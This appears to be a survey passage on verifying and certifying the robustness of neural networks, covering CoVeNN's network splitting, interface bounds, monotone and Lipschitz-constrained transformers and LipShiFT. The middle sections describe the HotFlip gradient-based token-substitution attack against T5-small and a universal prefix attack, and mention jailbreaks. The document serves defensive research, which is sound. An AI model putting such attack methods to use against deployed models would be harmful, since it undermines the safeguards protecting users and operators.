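A failed proof attempt can still improve the known limits on a neuron's value. For example, the verifier may be unable to prove that the value is at least −3, but may prove that it falls short of −3 by no more than 1. The value is then at least −4, which may be a better limit than the old one. CoVeNN uses the improved limits for the next part and repeats the process for up to four rounds.

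Duong and colleagues illustrate this with a small network cut in two, where two neurons cross the border.

| Step | Range of neuron 1 | Range of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First proved bounds | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
| Sampled values | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 |
| Candidate | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 |
| Proved after refinement | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 |

With the first bounds, the verifier cannot prove the property for the second half of the network. With the refined bounds it can.

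### What CoVeNN proved

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on four ResNets, which are convolutional networks with residual connections, and three variational autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. For each network, the methods tried to prove 20 robustness properties, with a limit of one hour per property. The table shows how many properties each method proved when CoVeNN used NeuralSAT as its underlying verifier.

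| Network | Layers | Parts | NeuralSAT alone | α,β-CROWN alone | CoVeNN without refinement | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 1–2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
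| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| All 140 properties | | | 14 | 11 | 45 | 95 |

Duong and colleagues' conference slides confirm the totals of 14, 45 and 95. The total of 11 for α,β-CROWN comes from the version they submitted for review.

Most of the zeros are due to a lack of memory on the graphics processor, which had 24 gigabytes. In a separate test with ten properties per network, both verifiers handled ResNets of up to nine blocks and ran out of memory at twelve. Moving the larger problems to the computer's main processor, with 128 gigabytes, did not help, because either the operating system stopped the program or a single pass took more than half an hour.

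The six-block ResNet fits in memory, so CoVeNN verifies it without cutting it and proves exactly as many properties as NeuralSAT. For the 36-block ResNet, cutting alone produces all 13 proofs. Refinement matters most for the autoencoders and the 18-block ResNet, but more refinement is not always better. CoVeNN proved 83 properties when it refined 64 neurons per round and 95 with its best settings. With 256 neurons per round, it proved only 91 or 92, because the additional checks used up the time.

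CoVeNN proved 59 properties when it used α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier. Duong and colleagues suspect that this version did worse on the autoencoders because several of α,β-CROWN's optimizations don't support one of the autoencoders' layer types. α,β-CROWN has also improved since then, for example with the method in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou et al., 2025). Another way around the memory limit is to leave the network whole and spread the verifier's matrices over several GPUs, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) proposes.

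None of the seven networks is a transformer, and none has layers designed to be monotone, convex or Lipschitz-bounded. The results therefore show that splitting a network into parts saves memory, but they don't show that it removes the worst-case difficulty, and a single part can still be NP-hard to verify.

Splitting a network can reduce the search if the interface sets are good enough. With 20 undecided ReLUs in each half, a complete verifier may face 2⁴⁰ cases, or about a trillion. Verifying the halves separately leaves at most 2 · 2²⁰ cases, or about two million. But a box bounds each value separately, so it loses the relations between values that make the hard instances hard. In the maximum cut network for a triangle, a box between the differences x_i − x_j and the ReLUs allows all three differences to be 1 or −1 at once, which gives an upper bound of 3 when the true maximum is 2.

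### What a box loses between two sublayers

A monotone sublayer has the same problem at its border, even though its own bounds are exact. Let its input be h = (t, t), with t between −1 and 1, and let it compute

h′ = h + ReLU(h).

Each output coordinate rises from −1 to 2, so two runs at input corners give the exact box, [−1, 2]². If the next layer computes h′₁ − h′₂, its true output is always 0, because the two coordinates are equal. But over the box, the difference ranges from −3 to 3.

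Refinement cannot fix this. To prove that the difference never exceeds 1, CoVeNN would need a box that contains both (−1, −1) and (2, 2), but every such box also contains (2, −1), where the difference is 3.

A ball gives an even looser bound here. The input lies in a ball of radius √2 around zero, and the sublayer has Lipschitz constant 2, so the output lies in a ball of radius 2√2. On that ball, the difference ranges from −4 to 4.

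A zonotope keeps most of the relation. Each ReLU has an input between −1 and 1, so the standard enclosure gives

h′₁ = 1.5t + ¼ + ¼e₁ and h′₂ = 1.5t + ¼ + ¼e₂.

The terms in t cancel in the subtraction, leaving ¼(e₁ − e₂), which lies between −½ and ½. Some error remains because the zonotope treats the errors of the two ReLUs as independent, although here they are equal.

The verifier can also store a bound on the difference between the two coordinates. The function s + ReLU(s) has a slope of 1 or 2, so if the input coordinates differ by at most δ, the output coordinates differ by at most 2δ. In the example δ is 0, so this contract gives an output difference of exactly 0. The contract uses monotonicity to get the box and a Lipschitz constant to limit the difference.

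For a whole text, the extra information takes a lot of memory. A text of n tokens with d coordinates each has nd values at the border between two sublayers. The last column below is for 100 tokens in the smallest GPT-2, where d = 768. The zonotope has as many noise terms as coordinates.

| Interface set | Range of h′₁ − h′₂ in the example | Numbers to store | 100 tokens in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
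| Ball | −4 to 4 | nd + 1 | 76,801 |
| Box | −3 to 3 | 2nd | 153,600 |
| Zonotope | −½ to ½ | nd(nd + 1) | 5.9 billion |
| Box with limits on every difference | 0 | nd(nd + 1) | 5.9 billion |

At four bytes per number, 5.9 billion numbers fill almost 24 gigabytes, the entire memory of the graphics processor that Duong and colleagues used. The zonotope also grows, because each of GPT-2's feed-forward sublayers has 3,072 hidden units per token with a curved activation, and so can add 307,200 noise terms for 100 tokens. If all of them were kept, the zonotope would take up about 118 gigabytes after one sublayer.

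A separate zonotope for each token needs only nd(d + 1) numbers, about 59 million in this case. This keeps the relations within each token but drops those between tokens. A feed-forward sublayer handles each token independently, so it can use these zonotopes directly. The next attention sublayer compares tokens, so the missing relations can make the bounds on its scores wider than necessary.

The verifier could also move the border from before the subtraction to after it. Only one value would then cross the border, but the part before it would no longer be monotone, so two corner runs would not be enough to bound that part.

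### Where to cut a transformer

Residual connections make some borders much more expensive than others. In

Z = X + Attn(Norm(X)),

X has to reach the addition as well as the attention sublayer, so a cut inside the sublayer has to pass on X together with the intermediate values. The cuts that pass on the fewest numbers come right after each addition, at Z or at the end of the block. In GPT-2, these cuts pass on 768 numbers per token. A cut through the hidden layer of the feed-forward network passes on five times as many, made up of 3,072 hidden values and the 768 numbers of the residual connection. For 100 tokens, a cut just after softmax passes on 60,600 attention weights, 76,800 value coordinates and 76,800 residual coordinates.

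It is usually better to include the residual connection in the sublayer's contract. If a sublayer computes f(x) = −x/2, with x between −1 and 1, then x + f(x) lies between −½ and ½. A verifier that bounds x and f(x) separately and adds the boxes gets −1.5 to 1.5. For a monotone sublayer, separate contracts lose no precision, because x and f(x) both reach their largest values at the same corner of the box. Adding their boxes therefore gives the exact range of each output coordinate.

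The position of the normalization step also affects what a cut has to pass on. The original transformer normalizes after the addition, so a cut right after the normalization passes on a single matrix with bounded entries. Most current models normalize before the sublayer, so a cut after an addition passes on values with no such bound, and a cut after the normalization has to pass on both X and Norm(X).

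Several recent projects work on parts of a transformer without connecting them into a proof about the whole. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks whether a small circuit extracted from a transformer makes the same decision when each value it receives from earlier layers varies within a set range. Extending this result to text would also require a proof that the earlier layers' outputs stay within those ranges. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, split classifiers by class instead of by layer. They test whether the combined submodels agree with the original near its decision boundaries, but don't prove that they agree on all inputs.

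Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, plan a complete chain of proofs for language models. They aim to verify simpler networks trained to imitate a layer and make its workings readable. They already bound the difference between a layer and its imitation for inputs inside boxes drawn around the values that the layer receives for reworded sentences. Each proof takes about 1.4 minutes on a laptop, but the boxes come from sampled sentences, so no one has proved that the outputs of earlier blocks stay inside them.

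To close this gap, Ladner and Althoff propose to verify each block and check that its output set fits into the next block's input box. If it doesn't fit, the verifier can spend more time computing a tighter bound or enlarge the next box, though a larger box may cause the same problem at a later block. Developers can also retrain a block so that its outputs vary less, which also shrinks the later boxes. So far the boxes are too small for the chain to work. At layer 6 of GPT-2, they would have to be about five times as large.

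## What has been achieved by constraining a transformer's sublayers?

Researchers have trained a transformer with monotone feed-forward sublayers, and others in which every sublayer has a limited Lipschitz constant. The monotone model resisted one kind of attack much better than an ordinary model, but nobody has proved a useful bound on its final output. The Lipschitz models have a bound on the whole network, but in large language models that bound has been small only when accuracy was poor. The image classifiers with the best certificates don't use attention.

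### Making only the feed-forward sublayers monotone

In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) constrained the feed-forward sublayers of T5-small and left attention and normalization unconstrained. T5-small is a Google language model with about 60 million parameters. Six blocks process the input text and six more generate the output. The constrained sublayers contain about 24 million parameters, or 40% of the model.

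The new sublayers are monotone along chosen directions, not in the coordinates of the embedding. A fixed matrix A contains one direction per row, and each direction is supposed to measure one aspect of meaning, such as the severity of a risk. A row can come from a linear classifier trained on pairs of prompts in which the second makes a stronger statement than the first. With its residual connection, the sublayer maps a token's vector h to

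F(h) = h + A†g(Ah).

Here g is a small network with non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations, and A† is a matrix with AA† = I. Multiplying both sides by A gives

AF(h) = Ah + g(Ah).

If z = Ah contains the token's values along the chosen directions, the sublayer turns z into z + g(z), which is monotone in z.

The sublayer is not necessarily monotone in h itself. For example, with two coordinates and the single direction h₁ − h₂, A = (1, −1) and A† has entries ½ and −½. The first output coordinate is then h₁ + ½g(h₁ − h₂), which can fall when h₂ rises. A verifier that describes h by a box therefore has to convert the box into bounds on Ah first, which can lose precision.

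Cooper and colleagues prove only that each constrained sublayer preserves the order along the chosen directions. The next attention sublayer can reverse that order, and exact verification remains NP-hard when attention is unconstrained. The proof also does not cover the residual sum if g takes a normalized vector as input, because raising one coordinate increases the divisor and lowers the others. The original T5 normalizes the input of every sublayer in this way.

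Monotonicity would still give a verifier exact limits on z + g(z) from two runs of g. However, if z lies between l and u, the width of the new range is

(u − l) + (g(u) − g(l)),

which is never smaller than u − l. An unconstrained sublayer can cancel part of its input and so narrow the range, but a monotone one with a residual connection cannot. Along the chosen directions, only attention and normalization could make the bounds narrower again.

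### How much harder the model was to attack

The main test used HotFlip, an attack that replaces up to five tokens in a news article before the model summarizes it. HotFlip computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's embedding and picks the five positions where the gradient is largest. At each position, it replaces the token with the one that should raise the loss most, judging by the gradient.

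Cooper and colleagues define a successful attack in two ways. In describing their set-up, they say an attack succeeds if it lowers the ROUGE-L score, which measures the overlap between the model's summary and a reference summary, by more than 10%. In their results section, they say it succeeds if it raises the loss by more than 10%. The second definition probably applies to the figures below, since the results reported with them are also changes in loss. They tested the attack on 100 articles from the CNN/DailyMail collection and measured the ROUGE-L scores on 200 articles without an attack. XSum is another collection of news articles.

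| Model | Successful attacks (%) | Average rise in loss | ROUGE-L, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-L, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained T5-small | 69 | 0.42 | 26.6 | 13.3 |
| Fine-tuned without the constraint | 63 | 0.35 | 25.0 | 13.3 |
| Fine-tuned with monotone sublayers | 19 | 0.14 | 24.2 | 12.9 |

The 69% success rate is for a model with no fine-tuning, and the 19% is for the monotone model. Fine-tuning without the constraint lowered the rate to 63%, so the constraint accounts for the drop from 63% to 19%. With 100 articles, chance can't explain a difference that large. The constraint lowered ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail by 0.8 points. The monotone model scores 2.4 points below the pretrained one, but most of that loss also appears without the constraint, perhaps because the fine-tuning data contained no CNN/DailyMail articles.

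However, the monotone model ended training with a higher validation loss than the unconstrained one, 2.54 compared with 2.21. If their losses on the test articles started from similar values, the attack would raise them to about 2.68 and 2.56 respectively, so the monotone model would still predict the reference summaries slightly worse even when both were attacked. A higher starting loss also makes a 10% rise harder to reach.

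Cooper and colleagues repeated the attack with two more random seeds and got identical results. The repetitions used the same trained models, so they don't show how much the success rate varies between training runs.

### Did the attack fail because the gradients were weak?

An attack that follows gradients can miss harmful substitutions if the gradients no longer point to them. Cooper and colleagues suggest that weak gradients explain their result. If the activations in g level off for large inputs, a neuron on the flat part has a slope near zero, and raising z further keeps it there because the first layer of g has no negative weights.

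A large change to the input can greatly change the output even where the slope is small. At an input of 10, the slope of the sigmoid is 0.000045. If the slope were constant, lowering the input by 20 would reduce the output by 0.0009, but the output falls from almost 1 to almost 0. Replacing a token can be a large change like this.

The explanation's scope is also uncertain. It requires an activation function that levels off for large inputs, and ReLU does not. It covers only increases in z, but a new token may lower some entries of z. The residual connection also passes gradients on at full strength.

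The second attack searches token by token, without following gradients, for a short sequence that raises the loss when placed in front of any article. This attack could have tested the explanation, but it raised the loss by only 0.97% for the pretrained model, 0.89% for the unconstrained fine-tuned one and 0.73% for the monotone one. Because it hardly harmed the first two models, its small effect on the monotone model is little evidence that the constraint protects it.

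Cooper and colleagues report no attack designed for the monotone model. Such an attack could measure the loss directly for many candidate substitutions, or find substitutions on the unconstrained model and try them on the monotone one. Brau and colleagues describe how defences tested only against existing attacks have repeatedly lost much of their effect against improved or better-tuned attacks. Cooper and colleagues also discuss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, but their experiments include none.

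The experiment shows that a transformer with monotone feed-forward sublayers can keep most of its summarization quality, and that HotFlip attacks then succeed much less often. It doesn't show whether harmful substitutions are fewer or only harder to find.

### Attention scores based on distance

To limit the sensitivity of a whole transformer, researchers have to change attention as well, because dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance:

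s_ij = −‖q_i − k_j‖² / √d_k.

Queries and keys share one weight matrix, so every token has distance zero to itself, and no other token can have a higher score.

The earlier example with the tokens 0, m and −m shows the effect. With squared distances and all weights equal to 1, the derivative of the first token's output with respect to that token is

(1 + 4m²e^(−m²)) / (1 + 2e^(−m²)).

This is 1.42 for m = 1 and almost exactly 1 for m = 10 and m = 100. With dot products, it was 67 for m = 10 and 6,667 for m = 100. A distant token can still shift the average a lot, but its weight shrinks much faster than its distance grows.

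As Luo and colleagues note, the bound for this kind of attention no longer depends on the size of the input, but it does depend on the length of the text. To see why, put half of the other n − 1 tokens at m and half at −m, and choose m so that m² = ln(n − 1). Each of them then has only 1/(n − 1) times the weight of the first token, but together they weigh as much as it does. The derivative is

½ + ln(n − 1),

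or 5.1 for 101 tokens and 9.7 for 10,001. The growth is slow, but a verifier that multiplies the constants of successive blocks has to include this factor every time.

Kim and colleagues tested distance-based attention in a character-level language model. They wanted invertible attention, for which a known Lipschitz constant is useful. They did not certify any predictions.

### LipsFormer

LipsFormer, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes four parts of a vision transformer. Luo and colleagues list the replacements:

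- CenterNorm subtracts the mean of a token's entries but does not divide by their spread.
- Cosine attention rescales queries and keys to a length of about 1 before comparing them, so no score can exceed a set limit.
- Each residual connection computes x + αf(x) with a small learned weight α.
- Training starts from weight matrices with a spectral norm of 1.

The small weights α keep the residual connections from doubling the Lipschitz constant at every sublayer. If a network has N sublayers with constant 1 and every α is 1/N, the whole network's constant is at most (1 + 1/N)^N, which is below 2.72 at any depth.

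However, LipsFormer does not limit the weight matrices after training has started. Cosine attention can also be very sensitive to changes in short vectors, because it divides a vector q by √(‖q‖² + ε), which magnifies changes near zero by a factor of 1/√ε. This factor is 1,000 when ε = 10⁻⁶ and unbounded when ε = 0, the setting in the official code.

Qi and colleagues were mainly interested in stable training and reported neither a Lipschitz constant for the finished model nor certified accuracy. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, later rebuilt LipsFormer's parts in a language model and calculated a bound of about 10¹³⁰ on its Lipschitz constant. With their ε of 10⁻⁶, one term in the formula for a single attention sublayer was 390 million times the norm of the key matrix.

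### Limiting the weights throughout training

Newhouse and colleagues also designed their own transformer, whose weights must stay within a limit throughout training. They measure the size of a token by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries, and the size of a text by that of its largest token. This norm removes the dependence on length. If every token attends to the same token and that token changes, all the outputs change, but the norm of the overall change is only that of the largest single change.

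Attention keeps its dot products but divides them by d_k instead of √d_k. Two vectors with an RMS of 1 have a dot product of at most d_k, so each score then lies between −1 and 1. If ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ are the largest RMS values among the queries, keys and values, the output of attention changes by at most

max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖))

times the sum of the changes in queries, keys and values. This factor is 1 if all three norms are at most 1. One change in the input alters the queries, keys and values together, so the design also divides the output by three.

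The residual connections compute a weighted average,

(1 − α)x + α·f(x),

where α is one divided by the number of residual connections. If f has constant 1, so does the average. The model has no normalization, and its activation function is GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, divided by its steepest slope of 1.1289.

After every training step, the program limits the norm of each weight matrix to a chosen maximum. It can divide the whole matrix by its largest singular value, or use a polynomial to shrink mainly the large singular values. Newhouse and colleagues prove that the second method maintains the limit throughout training with the Muon optimizer, whose steps have a known maximum size.

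The models have 145 million parameters and were trained on internet text. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly. The last column gives the largest value inside the network on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 14 |
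| LipsFormer's parts | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1 | 61 |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 is much weaker than the baseline. Its loss of 5.05 corresponds to choosing evenly among about 156 tokens, and the baseline's loss of 3.28 corresponds to about 27. Matching the baseline took weight norms of up to 16 and four times as much training text.

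The trade-off was much milder on a smaller task. A transformer with two million parameters and a bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the characters in Shakespeare's works. It had a lower loss than a standard baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been well tuned. The model has only three blocks, so its constants multiply across fewer layers.

### Why a bound of 10²⁶⁴ certifies nothing

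A classifier's certified radius is its margin divided by its Lipschitz bound and by a small factor. With a margin of 10 and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, the radius is below 10⁻²⁶³. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the certified set contains no 32-bit input other than the original.

The overall bound is so large because the attention bound depends on a worst-case limit on the size of its inputs. With 24 residual connections and weight norms of 16, an attention sublayer can enlarge the activations by a factor of up to 4.5 and a feed-forward sublayer by up to 10.4, so a block can enlarge them by up to about 47. The limit on the activations therefore exceeds 10¹⁸ before the last of the 12 blocks. The attention bound multiplies the size of the values by the size of the queries or keys, so it grows with the square of this limit and exceeds 10³⁶ in the last block alone.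 The method then multiplies the bounds of all the blocks together.

The largest activation measured on real text was 160, far below the worst-case bound. That measurement can't replace the bound, because it covers only one batch of text and a certificate has to cover every point in the input set. It also doesn't show how much the activations change when the input changes, and a network with small activations can still be very sensitive to small perturbations.

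Even the bound of 10 certifies less than it seems to, because it limits the RMS of the changes in all the output scores. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single score could change by √50,000, or about 224, times the RMS if the others stayed the same. To certify a lead of 5 over every other token with this bound alone, the perturbation has to stay below

5 / (√2 · 224 · 10) ≈ 0.0016,

while the embeddings themselves have an RMS of up to 1. Bounding the difference between two particular scores directly could give a larger radius, but Newhouse and colleagues do not report certified predictions for their language models.

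Certifying the figure of 10 would also require strict upper bounds on the actual weight norms, because the program estimates each largest singular value in only two steps and the norms exceeded their limits by around 10% in practice. In addition, the published formula for the feed-forward sublayers divides by 1.1289, although the rescaled activation already has a Lipschitz constant of 1. With weight norms of 1, this makes the bound for 12 blocks about 6% too small.

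### Attention as a step downhill

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, keep attention's dot products and exponentials but use its output differently. For a query x and tokens x₁, …, x_n, their sublayer computes

x − η Σ_j a_j A x_j, with a_j proportional to exp(x · Ax_j).

The sum is the gradient of the convex function log Σ_j exp(x · Ax_j), so the sublayer takes one gradient descent step on that function. The sublayer's Jacobian is I − ηC, where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ax_j under the attention weights. If no Ax_j is longer than M, the eigenvalues of C lie between 0 and M². For η ≤ 2/M², the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, so the sublayer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the query. The feed-forward sublayers use the CPL design, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for the same reason.

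For the earlier tokens 0, m and −m, with A = 1 and the tokens held fixed while the query moves away from zero, ordinary attention has a slope of 2m²/3. With the largest permitted step, η = 2/m², the new sublayer has a slope of 1 − 4/3 = −⅓ for every m. But the sublayer can then move the query by at most ηm = 2/m, so attention has little effect when the tokens are large.

The limit of 1 applies only when the query moves and the other tokens stay fixed. If the other tokens move, the output still has a finite Lipschitz constant, but it can exceed 1 and depends on the input region and the depth.

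The main theorem shows that, on a bounded set of inputs, such transformers can approximate any single-output function with constant 1 in the query and constant C in the surrounding text as closely as desired. The approximating transformer satisfies the same two limits, and the result holds for any number of tokens. The constraint alone therefore does not prevent a transformer from approximating functions that are themselves smooth enough.

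The theorem does not provide a certificate for a trained model. The linear maps at the beginning and end of the network may have any norm, and the theorem applies only to networks that happen to satisfy the limits as a whole. Furuya and colleagues also note that the permitted step size depends on the largest vector that can reach each attention sublayer, which may be hard to bound in practice. Like the corresponding result for residual networks, the theorem covers only a single output, whereas a classifier or language model needs many.

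### Fixed and sparse attention patterns

Attention becomes much easier to verify if its weights don't depend on the input. With a fixed weight matrix P, the sublayer computes PXW_V, which is linear, and its Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm is at most ‖P‖ · ‖W_V‖. If every token takes the average of the whole text, ‖P‖ is 1. If every token takes the average of itself and all earlier tokens, ‖P‖ is below 2 for text of any length. But if every token in a text of n tokens copies the same token, ‖P‖ is √n, so fixing the weights does not guarantee a small constant.

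Fixed attention weights also allow the whole network to be monotone. The entries of P are non-negative, so attention is monotone if the value and output matrices have no negative entries either. If the feed-forward sublayers are also monotone and there is no normalization, every block is monotone, and two runs give the exact range of each output over a box of inputs. However, fixed weights prevent the network from attending to tokens based on their content.

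Sparse attention keeps this ability but lets each token attend to only a few others, such as those in a small window. This reduces bounds that depend on sequence length. In the example for distance-based attention, the derivative falls from 7.4 with 1,025 tokens to 3.3 with a window of 17. The worst-case difficulty remains, because Ataei proved that bounding a head exactly is NP-hard even with two tokens.

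When the number of tokens is fixed, as in an image classifier, Castin and colleagues suggest dividing the output of attention by their bound on its Lipschitz constant. For the settings of a small GPT-2 with 100 tokens, that bound was about 26,600, so attention would add very little to the residual connection. Increasing the value weights would not help, because the bound grows in proportion to them.

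Another option is to limit how much attention a token can receive. Sinkhorn attention alternately rescales the rows and columns of the attention matrix until the weights each token gives and the weights it receives both sum to 1. Such a matrix has a spectral norm of 1, which rules out the case where all tokens copy the same one. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) derives a Lipschitz bound for these heads that does not depend on the length of the text. The bound contains the factor 1 + 2Be^(4B), where B is a constant that also does not depend on the length. This factor is about 110 for B = 1 and about 11,900 for B = 2, so B must be small.

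### Replacing attention with shifts

*LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) replaces attention in a vision transformer with a shift that moves some of each patch's features to neighbouring patches. A shift only changes where numbers are stored, so it can't increase the distance between two inputs. The model, LipShiFT, also uses LipsFormer's CenterNorm, the MaxMin activation and a loss function that rewards large margins.

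The table compares it with CHORD LiResNet (a convolutional network with residual connections) and CertViT (a vision transformer with distance-based attention) at the usual 2-norm radius of 36/255. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Network | CIFAR-10, unperturbed | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-100, certified | TinyImageNet, certified |
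|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD LiResNet | 87.0 | 78.1 | 50.1 | 37.0 |
| LipShiFT | 71.8 | 63.2 | 34.1 | 28.1 |
| LipShiFT with extra training images | 73.6 | 65.2 | 35.8 | – |
| CertViT | 75.1 | 33.1 | 9.1 | 2.3 |

CertViT classifies slightly more unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly than LipShiFT but certifies only about half as many. The comparison does not isolate the effect of attention, because the two models also differ in training and in other layers, and CertViT starts from a pretrained network. The convolutional network, which also had extra training images, remains well ahead of both. On CIFAR-10, it certifies 12.9 percentage points more than LipShiFT's better result.

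LipShiFT's reported certified accuracy may be too high. Menon and colleagues multiply the model's Lipschitz constant by 1 − p, where p is the share of features that training randomly switches off (dropout). They don't prove that this is valid. Dropout is inactive when the finished model classifies an image, and in the usual implementation the features then keep their full size, so the constant does not shrink. With p = 0.6, the rule makes every certified radius 2.5 times as large. That setting had the highest certified accuracy and the lowest ordinary accuracy in their tests, which they attribute to this rule.

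Under a set of strong attacks at the same radius, LipShiFT still classified 65.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, or 66.5% when trained with the extra images. Both figures are above the certified accuracies, so the attacks did not reveal an error in the certificates, but this doesn't prove the certificates correct.

*LipNeXt* (2026) also uses shifts, because there is no simple way to control the Lipschitz constant of attention. It reports higher ordinary and certified accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, and its certificates need no correction for dropout. But the shifts are the same for every image, and in this respect the network is more like a convolutional network than a transformer.

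### Certificates for transformers that keep attention

In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification, and the results for CertViT support this view. LipShiFT reaches the usual radius for a majority of CIFAR-10 images if its constants are correct, but it drops attention to do so.

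Some transformers that keep self-attention do have certificates. Havens, Araujo and colleagues, in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, analyse ordinary attention near a given input, where its Lipschitz constant is finite, and obtain useful certified radii for vision transformers. For text, *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) makes all the linear maps inside attention orthogonal and bounds the contribution of each element of the softmax. The resulting certificates hold with certainty on several language tasks and improve on earlier ones for transformers. Both results are consistent with Brau and colleagues, who compare transformers with convolutional image classifiers, where results are much stronger.

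Two more recent works, from November 2026, do not close the gap either. Ataei bounds the output of one attention head at a time. The result for Sinkhorn attention bounds a sublayer's sensitivity, but turning that bound into useful radii would still require training a classifier with large enough margins.
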